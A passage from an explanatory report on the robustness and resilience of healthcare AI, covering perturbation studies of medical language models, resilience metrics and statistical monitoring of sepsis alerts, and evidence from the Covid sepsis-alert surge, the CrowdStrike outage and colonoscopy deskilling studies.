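The study also tested cheaper and more specialised versions of a model. Extra training on medical text made a small Qwen model worse at handling contradictions: it abandoned 14 of its 28 correct judgments, compared with 9 of 33 before the training. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to test a "medical" model as carefully as a general one. A compressed Qwen model had a flip rate of only 5% on contradictions, but it extracted very little information once the cases became cluttered. Shen and colleagues blame the compression,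 but they compared the model with Qwen3-Max rather than its own uncompressed version, which may account for part of the difference.

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found that false information reduced accuracy more than everyday wording did. Replacing professional terms with lay ones lowered the accuracy of a group of small open models by 1.8 points on average and did not lower GPT-4.1 Nano's. Inserting false content lowered accuracy by an average of 6.8 points for the small models and by 8 points for GPT-4.1 Nano. The effect also depended on the task and the model.

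These studies don't settle whether the gaps have narrowed. Some show signs of progress. Reasoning models' performance dropped least in Bedi and colleagues' test, and Gu and colleagues found that newer models did modestly better, even under the study's stricter conditions. But the 2026 studies used different cases and measures from those of 2025, so their results can't be compared to show a trend. Measuring one would require testing old and new models on the same altered questions.

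Newer models may have seen old test questions in training, which makes reusing them a problem. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) partly solves this with a benchmark that can be regenerated with new questions. However, the benchmark measures medical reasoning, and a robustness test would still need an altered version of each question.

### Are the tests realistic?

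One objection is that treating patients doesn't involve choosing from five options, one of them "None of the other answers", so a model could fail such a test and still be useful on a ward. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* raises a similar objection to the field as a whole, since only a third of the studies it reviewed used scenarios that resembled real clinical exchanges.

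The objection is strongest against Bedi and colleagues' test, but it applies equally to the original exam. If a developer cites an exam score to show that a model is ready for clinical use, it is fair to check whether the score holds after a small change to the exam. Gourabathina told MIT News that models are often tested on exam questions and then used for quite different tasks. A drop in the score therefore weakens the case for a model but doesn't show how often it would fail in practice.

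This objection applies less to the altered messages, since patients do make typing errors and write in capitals. The reviewers classed a companion study by some of the same researchers as implausible because it changed a basic attribute of the patient. That judgement seems too strict. A hospital sees men and women with the same symptoms, and comparing two versions of a message with the patient's sex changed is a practical way to check that it treats them alike.

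### Are clinicians any steadier?

Wording also influences people, so a model's inconsistency is more informative when compared with people's. In the companion study, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) put the same three questions about 800 case descriptions to four language models and 36 medical students. The models were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a larger Palmyra-Med.

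They conclude that changes of gender and tone affect models more than people. This conclusion is less secure because it rests on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version of a case predicts the answer to another. Mutual information is always low when nearly every answer is the same, and the models almost never recommended managing at home. A model that recommended it for 2% of patients and never changed its answers would score about 0.10. A group of students who recommended it for 40% and changed a fifth of their answers could score about 0.18, and so look steadier than the model despite changing their answers far more often.

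The result for format is more convincing. When the students read an AI-written summary instead of the original description, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often and tests or referrals 20% less often. The models' average recommendations hardly changed. The summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms.

This matters to any hospital that uses AI to write summaries. A test of the model alone would show stable recommendations, but the students who read its summaries sent more patients home. The students were early in their training, though, and experienced doctors might notice what the summaries left out.

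### Does a lower score mean harm?

A model's score can fall without anyone being harmed. If the Epic model misses a case, a nurse may still notice that the patient is deteriorating. In the altered-message study, however, wrongly reduced care became more common even though accuracy stayed the same. Because a score is a poor guide to harm, testers have to look at which errors increased and who would catch them.

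Trials with real patients measure benefit and harm more directly. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials. Forty had positive results, nine found no difference, four were mixed and one was negative. Systems that recognise patterns in images and signals gave consistent benefits. Results varied more for tools that predict outcomes or support decisions, such as sepsis alerts, and depended on how well the tools fitted into staff's work.

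These results are good evidence that AI can help patients, but they provide little evidence about robustness. No two of the trials tested the same system in the same clinical context, so they can't show whether a benefit found in one hospital would persist in another. The Epic study did compare one model across four health systems, but it was not designed to measure the model's effect on deaths.

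### Well-tested and barely tested disturbances

| Disturbance | Strength of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A new hospital | Good for sepsis alerts, with several outside tests of one product | The sites adjusted the newer version before use |
| Misleading or hostile prompts to language models | Plentiful | Many would not arise in ordinary care |
| Tone, typing errors and layout | Fair, with repeated runs as a baseline | Mostly older models |
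| Patients who contradict their test results | Limited | 40 cases in the main study |
| Missing information | Limited | Mostly exam questions without their images |
| Changes over time at one hospital | Very little | Most studies compare sites or wordings, not dates |

Research on the robustness of medical language models relies heavily on misleading and adversarial prompts. Of the 33 studies reviewed in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, 49% used misleading prompts and 39% used adversarial ones. Only 12% varied the clinical context, and 6% removed part of the input. The review's search ended in September 2025, so the balance may have shifted since.

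Researchers have also rarely studied combinations of disturbances. Wong and colleagues checked the new Epic model by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no large differences beyond those expected from each group's rate of sepsis. Because that check used ordinary data, it can't show whether late blood results would reduce the model's performance more for one group than for another. The invented hospital's requirements limit this kind of difference.

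The same hospital could not use these studies to answer its question about lactate. Wong and colleagues' results could help it choose between two versions of a product, but those results don't include a test with a new blood analyser.

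## Measuring resilience

Measuring resilience requires testing the software and timing how long people take to notice and repair faults, because the harm from a fault depends partly on how long it lasts. A small fault that nobody notices for weeks can affect more patients than a severe one that staff fix in two days.

### The performance curve

Researchers usually measure resilience from a graph of a system's performance over time. Mentges and colleagues prefer to call this graph a "performance curve" rather than the common "resilience curve", because it plots performance. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) counts a system as recovered once its performance reaches an acceptable value.

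Two hypothetical sepsis alerts, A and B, show what the curve can measure. Each runs in a hospital where ten patients a day develop sepsis. Both normally have a sensitivity of 0.80, and neither hospital accepts less than 0.75. Alert A's sensitivity falls to 0.72 and stays there for 60 days. Alert B's falls to 0.40 but returns to 0.80 after two days.

| Quantity | Meaning | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|---|
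| Lowest level | The worst performance reached | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Detection time | From the start of the fall until someone knows | 51 days | Less than a day |
| Recovery time | From the start of the fall until performance is acceptable | 60 days | 2 days |
| Level after recovery | Where performance settles | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Total loss, L | Area between normal and actual performance | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Extra patients missed | L × 10 patients a day | 48 | 8 |

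The formula for total loss is

L = ∫ (Q0 − Q(t)) dt.

Q0 is performance before the disturbance, Q(t) is performance at time t, and the integral runs from the start of the fall until recovery. If performance drops by a constant amount until recovery, the integral is the size of the drop times its duration, so A loses 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 and B loses 0.40 × 2 = 0.8. A is more robust because its sensitivity fell by 8 points and B's by 40, but the disturbance caused A to miss six times as many additional patients as B.

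This measure comes from earthquake engineering. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces it to work by Bruneau and colleagues in 2003 on how communities cope with earthquakes. An earthquake cuts performance almost at once and repairs restore it gradually, so the lost area is roughly a triangle. In 2017, another team proposed a trapezoid, which allows for a period when performance stays low before recovery begins. This period makes up nearly all of A's curve, and it matters a great deal for AI because people can't repair a fault until they notice it.

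Researchers don't agree on when to start measuring recovery time. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of disruptions to metro services, starts from the lowest point of the curve. A supplier might prefer to start when the hospital reports the fault, which would cut A's measured recovery time from 60 days to 9. A contract needs to specify the starting point.

### Why no single number is enough

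Very different failures can have the same total loss. An alert that fell to 0.40 for 12 days would lose 4.8, as much as A lost in 60 days. *6G Resilience* (2025), a white paper on future mobile networks, illustrates the same problem with two different recoveries that get the same score. It describes measuring resilience in communication systems as a largely unsolved problem.

B's worst day may also be intolerable, even if its total loss is small. On each of its two bad days, B misses six of the ten patients with sepsis instead of the usual two. Suppose the nurses' own checks find 60% of the patients an alert misses. Nurses would then examine 89% of patients with sepsis in time during A's fault but only 76% during B's. If the hospital's minimum were 85%, only B's fault would take the hospital below it.

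A ratio can mislead as much as a total because it depends on the period measured. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) includes a common ratio, the area under the actual curve divided by the area expected without the disruption. Over 60 days, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.98. Over a whole year, A also scores 0.98, because the other 305 days were normal. Anyone comparing two products by this ratio has to use the same period for both.

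Neither measure works well for a system that settles at a new level. If an alert stayed at 0.78 permanently, its loss would look trivial at first but would equal A's after 240 days. If a repaired alert did better than before, at 0.82, and the assessor kept counting, 240 days at that level would cancel A's entire loss on paper, even though the 48 missed patients would not be treated any sooner.

It is safer to report loss of performance and recovery time separately and set a maximum acceptable value for each. *Network resilience* (2020) describes one measure that does this, the probability that a system stays within both limits. A system that collapses therefore exceeds a limit even if it recovers quickly, as does one that loses little performance but takes too long to recover.

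### Why the small fault lasted 60 days

A hospital can only estimate the alert's sensitivity by counting how many patients with sepsis it flagged, and that count varies by chance. Even when the alert is working normally, it will catch six or fewer of the day's ten cases about one day in eight.

The number of cases needed to detect a fall from p0 to p1 is roughly

n = [1.96 √(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.84 √(p1(1 − p1))]² / (p0 − p1)².

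The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting changes in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. For a fall from 0.80 to 0.72, n is about 211. At ten cases a day, collecting that many takes about 21 days.

The hospital also has to wait for someone to confirm which patients had sepsis. If that takes 30 days, nobody knows about A's fault until day 51. Repairs take another nine days, until day 60. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that staff know the normal sensitivity exactly. If they had to estimate it from an earlier sample of the same size, they would need about 450 cases in each sample.

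B's fault is obvious sooner because the number of alerts drops sharply. Suppose each alert normally sounds 40 times a day, including false alarms, and B's fault cuts off half the wards, reducing the count to 20. Without a fault, the daily count would almost always stay between 21 and 59, so one day's count is enough to raise suspicion without waiting for a diagnosis.

A's fault might reduce the daily count of alerts from 40 to 36. Nobody would notice that drop on any one day, but it would stand out in an average over about 19 days. If staff had watched the count and needed the same nine days for repairs, the fault would have lasted 28 days and A would have missed about 22 extra patients instead of 48. This works only if nothing else changes the number of alerts. A mild flu season could cause the same drop, and a fault that added false alarms while missing real cases might leave the count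 unchanged.

### Monitoring with and without confirmed outcomes

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals treat monitoring as a formal statistical test. Staff choose the largest fall in performance they will tolerate, and the test raises an alarm when there is strong evidence of a larger one. The paper cites a review that found a monitoring plan for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

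A formal test makes error rates explicit, but allowing a tolerance can make it very slow. If the hospital tolerated a fall to 0.75, it would need about 1,320 cases, or 132 days, for an 80% chance of showing that A's true sensitivity was below that, even in a test that looked only for falls. Waiting for such proof would leave the fault in place for months, so it makes more sense to investigate at the first good evidence of any fall, then use the tolerance to decide how urgently to act.

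Surrogate outcomes, which are early signs that usually agree with the final diagnosis, can shorten the wait for diagnoses. Dolin and colleagues mention billing codes and laboratory results as examples. A hospital might count a patient as septic if doctors took blood cultures and continued antibiotics for four days, which would cut the 30-day wait to less than a week. The surrogate will be wrong for some patients, though, and a new antibiotics policy could suddenly change its meaning.

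Staff can also monitor the data going into the model, which requires no diagnosis. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend this when outcomes arrive late. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applies the idea to medical images by detecting scans unlike those the model learned from. For the sepsis alert, tracking the average lactate result each day would quickly reveal a new blood analyser.

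Input monitoring produces more false alarms because many changes in the inputs do no harm. A hospital that watched 40 independent inputs, each with a limit that chance alone would breach on 0.27% of days, would get a false alarm about every ten days. Input monitoring can also miss real problems. For example, Feng and colleagues note that new treatment guidelines can change how a patient's medication history relates to later blood pressure. They suggest that the people who monitor AI join the hospital's mailing lists to hear about planned changes in advance.

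Testing a model on a fixed set of past cases with known answers immediately reveals a different kind of fault, a bad update. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for governing medical AI that developers keep updating, includes a demonstration with a sepsis model and 4,067 patients' records. At each of 11 assessments, the system tested the current model on those records and flagged it for rejection if sensitivity fell below 0.65. This test can't detect problems caused by a new blood analyser, because the stored results came from the old equipment, so the system also calculates a separate score for changes in incoming data.

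Schools have an advantage here because a teacher can supply the right answer whenever the school is willing to spend the teacher's time on it. Smaller faults take more re-marking to detect. If the hypothetical essay marker's agreement with teachers fell from 90% to 60%, re-marking about 12 essays would probably reveal it, which would take two hours at ten minutes each. Detecting a fall to 82% would take about 130 essays and nearly 22 hours. Two teachers who each mark for four hours a day would need almost all of the three days the school has allowed for noticing a fault.

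### False alarms against delay

Long before they used AI, hospitals had ways to tell whether a run of poor results was due to more than chance. One is the control chart, which plots a measure over time with limits that mark its normal range. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used births from 2001 to 2004 to set a baseline, then checked the births of 2005 for a rise in babies with low Apgar scores, which measure a newborn's condition. Feng and colleagues recommend the same tools for clinical AI.

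A simple Shewhart chart judges each point separately, such as one day's count of alerts, so it suits sudden faults like B's. A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, suits faults like A's because it adds up weak evidence. In one version, each patient with sepsis changes a running total by the logarithm of how much likelier the result would be with the fault than without it:

missed case: ln(0.28 / 0.20) = +0.34

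caught case: ln(0.72 / 0.80) = −0.11

The total can't go below zero. While the alert works normally, catches outweigh misses and the total keeps sinking back. During A's fault it tends to climb, and the chart raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. The approximate averages for two thresholds are:

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Time to detect A's fault, once diagnoses are in |
|---|---|---|
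| 2 | About a month | 7 days |
| 4 | About a year | 17 days |

The right threshold depends on the hospital. If a false alarm takes up one morning of an engineer's time, twelve a year is acceptable in exchange for ten days' earlier warning. But if every alarm means switching the alert off, or if staff have started to ignore the chart, the higher threshold is better.

Monitoring takes longer when a hospital has few cases. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, used simulations to study CUSUM charts and stress that a hospital's size and its usual failure rate affect the results. A hospital with two sepsis cases a day would need 15 weeks to collect 211 of them. A hospital with ten a day would need just as long to collect 211 cases among patients on beta blockers, if it monitored them separately and they made up a fifth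 of its cases. Dolin and colleagues accept that no monitoring plan can combine few false alarms, quick detection, low labelling costs and detailed results for every group.

The choice of baseline also affects which faults are detected. *Automated linac downtime tracking across 4 radiation oncology clinics* used control charts to detect breakdowns of radiotherapy machines by comparing each day's activity with a rolling average of earlier days. A 45-day average worked best. Averages over fewer than 30 days caused more false alarms, and averages over more than 60 made lasting changes harder to detect. A 45-day rolling average could be a poor way to detect A's fault, because by day 46 of the fault it would contain only bad days and 36 alerts would look normal. A fixed baseline avoids that problem but needs adjusting for the seasons.

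### Getting the numbers before a real failure

Buyers need to know a system's recovery time before a disaster happens. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements with practical checks. For resilience, these include stress tests and "chaos engineering", which means deliberately causing faults in a setting much like the live one. For human fallback, however, the check only requires that a mechanism for handing control to a person exists. A school could pass with a written procedure for re-marking essays, even if nobody had ever timed the procedure.

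To inject a fault without putting patients at risk, the hospital can run a second copy of the sepsis alert on live data without connecting it to the nurses' phones. On a date that the monitoring team doesn't know, an engineer lowers every lactate result in the copy by 15%. The hospital records when the team notices the problem, finds the cause and has a working correction. These times, together with the copy's sensitivity, are enough to draw a performance curve. The exercise can't show whether a nurse would have noticed receiving fewer alerts.

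To measure how well a ward copes with losing its alerts, the hospital has to withdraw them without warning. One safe method is to send the ward's alerts to a senior nurse for a shift. The nurse times how long the ward takes to notice and start extra checks, and steps in immediately if a flagged patient needs an examination. Staff may be slow to notice, because a shift without alerts can be normal. If a hospital has 40 alerts a day spread evenly over ten wards, a ward will go a whole eight-hour shift without one about a quarter of the time.

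Restoring the system from a backup tests the technical side of recovery. Engineers load the latest backup onto a spare machine, time the restoration, and run a set of stored cases to check that the results match those of the live system. This last step is easy to skip, but if the backup predates the lactate correction, the restored alert will start promptly and still have the old fault. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) similarly warns that in remote surgery, a restored connection may still be too slow to use safely.

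Drills with staff test the assumptions behind the recovery times. If the invented hospital practised its call for extra nurses on a Tuesday morning, the drill would be easy to pass but would show little about whether the call would work on a weekend night. At the school, two teachers could mark a sample of last year's essays by hand to check the assumed ten minutes per essay. If each essay took 15 minutes, marking all 240 would take seven and a half days instead of five. With the three days needed to notice the fault, the total would be ten and a half days, more than the ten school days available.

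One successful drill is weak evidence of resilience. Even if a hospital passed ten drills out of ten, its true failure rate could still plausibly be one in four. Most hospitals may be unable to run ten large exercises, but they can practice the small parts, such as the call for extra nurses, much more often.

### Measuring AI agents and the people who use them

In 2021, Eigner and colleagues listed measuring and monitoring the resilience of AI as an open area of research. Proposals have since multiplied, particularly for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of measures and benchmarks, includes one called multi-step task resilience:

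MTR = (tasks in which the agent recovers from its own error or an ambiguity / all multi-step tasks) × 100.

This formula can give a higher score to an agent that makes more errors. Suppose one agent makes errors in 50 of 100 tasks and recovers in 40 of them, while another makes errors in 5 and recovers in all 5. The first scores 40% and the second 5%, though the second completed more tasks. Dividing by the number of tasks with an error would instead give 80% and 100%. Testers could also plant the same error in every task, so that both agents have the same number of chances to recover.

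*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), which concerns AI agents that act in a physical environment, measures the extra work an agent needs to return to acceptable performance, relative to the work that remained when the disturbance began. Hospitals could use the same idea, since a performance curve leaves out effort. If three and a half extra nurses cover for the alert for 12 hours, the curve may stay above the minimum, but the recovery has taken 42 hours of nursing time from other patients.

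Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, propose measuring the resilience of people who use AI. They suggest a trial in which researchers would plant errors in an AI tool's output and record whether users notice, how long it takes to reach someone who can help, and how long it takes to restore acceptable performance. The researchers would also remove the tool temporarily to see whether work continues safely. For schools, the paper suggests exercises in which pupils make their own judgement before seeing an AI answer that may contain a plausible mistake.

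Liu and colleagues also want organisations to track how well staff perform without AI over a period of months. If results with the tool improve while results without it get worse, staff are becoming less able to take over when the tool fails, even though every routine measure looks good. A hospital could test this by giving nurses 20 recorded cases every few months and asking them to identify, without AI, which patients need urgent attention. This is still a plan for research, and they acknowledge that most existing studies measure productivity or reliance on AI instead of resilience.

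A service should also learn from its failures. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* suggests measuring the share of identified causes that lead to a new safeguard, how long it takes to put a repair in place everywhere, and how quickly repeat incidents become rarer. The first measure is the easiest to inflate, because a manager can write a new rule after every incident whether or not it helps. Repeat incidents are better evidence, but a single hospital may have too few to show a trend.

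### Rehearsing for the unforeseen

These exercises test only the failures a hospital has thought of, but resilience is supposed to cover the others too. Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte (2024), in *Do we practice what we preach?*, find that researchers usually define resilience as a general capacity to cope with disruption, but often measure it with one performance curve from one event. In their example, a flood never gets past the dikes, so the pumps behind them play no part. The curve therefore contains no information about the pumps, though they might matter greatly in the next flood.

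Performance can also stay level while resilience falls. If a storm destroys a spare power line, customers still have electricity, but the next storm is more likely to cut it off. Similarly, the hospital whose nurses gave up their own sepsis checks had lost its backup, and a graph of its performance would not have shown the loss until the alert failed.

Halekotte and colleagues recommend collecting many curves, from events of different kinds and sizes, and combining them with checks on the features that help a system cope, such as spare equipment. They admit that experts tend to choose these checks with particular events in mind, and that researchers seldom test whether a high score leads to a better recovery.

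Some capacities are much the same whatever causes the failure. Nurses who switch to checks every two hours do the same work whether the alert stopped because of a power cut, a faulty update or the supplier's bankruptcy. Provided the backup survived, the time it takes to load doesn't depend much on what destroyed the original. A rehearsal with an invented cause is therefore good evidence about switching over and restoring in a real failure whose cause is unknown.

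The reply is weaker for detection, because detection time depends heavily on the fault. The same hospital might detect B's collapse within a day and A's slow loss after seven weeks, so no drill can establish a single detection time for all faults. The hospital can instead test by symptom. An exercise might present staff with no alerts, too few alerts, a slow decline, or believable results that are wrong for one group of patients. There are far fewer symptoms than causes, although a new fault could still produce a symptom that nobody has tested.

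An unforeseen event, such as a cyberattack, could also disable the alert, the phones and the backup together. An exercise that removes only the alert would then underestimate the recovery time. The hospital can remove two or three systems, chosen at random, in the same exercise so that planners don't pick only the combinations they already know how to handle.

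## What happens when healthcare AI fails or is taken away

Hospitals have published little about what happens when their AI stops working. The best evidence comes from two unplanned events and a few studies of doctors who worked without AI or got wrong advice from it. In spring 2020, nurses complained that a sepsis alert was sounding too often, and their hospital switched it off. In July 2024, a faulty software update disrupted hundreds of US hospitals, many of which recovered within six hours. Neither event provides evidence of how patients fared, and the studies found conflicting results on whether AI weakens doctors' skills.

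### A sepsis alert that sounded too often

The University of Michigan was using the first version of Epic's sepsis model when Covid-19 arrived. Nurses reported getting too many alerts, and the university paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) measured how much alerts had risen at Michigan and three other health systems. They applied the same threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day. This makes the hospitals comparable, but the totals may differ from the number of alerts nurses received.

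| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first Covid case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%. Part of the change in the last column occurred because hospitals cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and a larger share set off the alert. But having fewer healthy patients can't increase the total number of alerts. The extra 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from patients whose scores had risen.

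A hospital tracking only the number of alerts would have noticed the problem late. One week after the first case, the total number of alerts was slightly below normal, but the share of patients with an alert had already begun to rise. At Michigan, nurses warned the hospital about the problem. If Michigan's alerts followed the average pattern, the hospital switched them off within about two weeks of the total starting to rise.

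The nurses noticed this disturbance because it made their phones ring more often. If Covid had instead lowered the scores of patients with sepsis, the phones would have rung less often and the nurses would have had no reason to complain.

Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy, so their figures can't show whether it was robust. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave died or needed a transfer to intensive care, so many of the alerts may have correctly identified very ill people. Even those alerts could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, and Covid is viral.

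Michigan removed the alert. This spared nurses the interruptions, but it was safe only if staff kept looking for sepsis in some other way. Wong and colleagues don't describe what staff did instead or say when the alerts resumed, so we can estimate roughly how long the problem with the alert took to detect, but not how long recovery took.

Researchers drew mostly management lessons. In the supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) advise hospitals to set up a committee that understands both the AI system and its clinical use, and to work with developers on a checklist and continuing monitoring. Karandeep Singh, who worked on both papers, stressed the limits on staff time, saying in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can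 respond to only so many alerts.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of computers running Microsoft Windows, and those that installed it crashed. The outage is evidence about the infrastructure that AI depends on, not about AI itself.

In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the damage by checking every few hours whether hospitals' systems responded over the internet. They had data from before the outage because they were already running these scans to detect ransomware attacks. Of 2,232 hospitals, 759 (34%) showed a disruption.

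The researchers then investigated 1,098 affected services. They classified 239 as directly involved in patient care, including fetal monitoring, access to scans and staff portals for patient records. Another 169 supported the hospital's operations, such as staff rotas. More than half of the 1,098 services were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify.

The crashed computers were easy to notice but slow to repair, because someone had to go to each machine. Even so, scans of hospitals' internet addresses suggested that 58% recovered within six hours, while 8% took more than 48. In a separate check of 52 organisations whose record systems had stopped answering outside requests, the median recovery time was 5.1 hours. These figures don't show how wards were affected, and some hospitals may have kept a system running internally while it appeared to be down from outside.

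Most of these recoveries would have met the invented hospital's 12-hour limit for restoring its sepsis alert. A 48-hour outage, however, would require three and a half additional nurses around the clock, or 168 hours of extra nursing time. The hospital might struggle to find those nurses if the software that lists who is on call had also crashed.

Outages caused by cyberattacks can last much longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a viewpoint article on the CrowdStrike incident, reports that when a successful attack forces a hospital onto its downtime procedures, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average. Covering for the hypothetical alert for that long would take about 2,000 nursing hours, so a plan based on borrowed staff would fail.

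Tully and colleagues did not count AI tools separately. They think doctors at some hospitals probably lost the decision support in their record systems, which could include sepsis alerts. Their scans were less able to detect problems with cloud services, so the scans could easily have missed an outage of an AI note-taking tool that runs on its supplier's servers. Such a tool can also fail while the hospital's own network is working, and the CrowdStrike recovery times don't show how long that kind of outage would last.

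Tully and colleagues could not measure harm to patients either, because they lacked data on patients' outcomes that would apply across hospitals. Earlier research does link unplanned outages to more errors and slower work. To their knowledge, theirs was the first study to quantify this outage's effects on healthcare, and no organisation in the United States could track such failures nationally as they happened.

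### Bainbridge's argument

At Michigan and in the CrowdStrike outage, hospital staff had to work without some of their usual software. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this can go badly. People who rarely do a task by hand get worse at it, but they have to take over when the automation fails, which is often when the task needs more skill than usual.

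Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, but that their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

In a hospital, a sepsis alert could weaken its own fallback, which is nurses checking patients themselves. Nurses who remember doing regular checks might manage well during an outage in the alert's first year, but ten years later, most nurses on the ward might never have worked without it.

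### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The most direct evidence on this question comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

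*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations without AI in the three months before the introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

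This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. He also doubted that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

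Whether a doctor has lost a skill or picked up a bad habit makes no difference to a patient examined during an outage, but it matters to the hospital because a habit may be quicker to correct.

The study's other results give the critics some support. With AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%, still lower than before AI was introduced. Loss of skill could explain this if the AI only partly compensated for it, but so could a heavier workload or a change in patients. The drop in detection without AI was also uneven. In examinations by the five female doctors, the rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall drop. For the 14 men, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that chance could explain. These groups are too small to show that sex matters, but the average drop of six points may not describe a typical doctor.

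It is also unclear whether the missed growths were the dangerous ones. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination was almost unchanged, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. Doctors found cancer in 0.8% of examinations before and 1.2% after, though there were only 14 cases in total.

Two later publications found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, without laboratory confirmation of what it was.

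| Study | Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, adenomas | 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, polyps of 5 mm or more | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, polyps of 5 mm or more | 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients and doctors, the only clear change in Norway was that less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. But the study doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall of roughly five percentage points. These doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, with an average of about two years between their first examination in the study and those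 in its last period, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss.

Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any effect might fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, both studies could be right, and the Polish one would be the better guide to a sudden outage, because doctors would have no time to readjust.

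The other publication is Okumura, Kudo and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), from a single Japanese centre with AI in half its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and the doctors with the highest initial detection rates improved. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over that time, so this study can't isolate the effect of AI either.

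*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Doctors found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer in the rooms without AI. Distraction would be a serious fault in the AI itself rather than in the fallback. But twice the rate of cancer is a very large effect for distraction alone, and the study did not randomise patients, so the two groups may also have differed in some undetected way.

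Trainees may be more vulnerable than experienced doctors because they might never develop a skill. The same concern applies to pupils. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could hide a trainee's weaknesses until the trainee has to work without it. The evidence so far is thin and mixed. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors and concluded that those who trained with AI did better in their later examinations.

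### When the AI is wrong but still running

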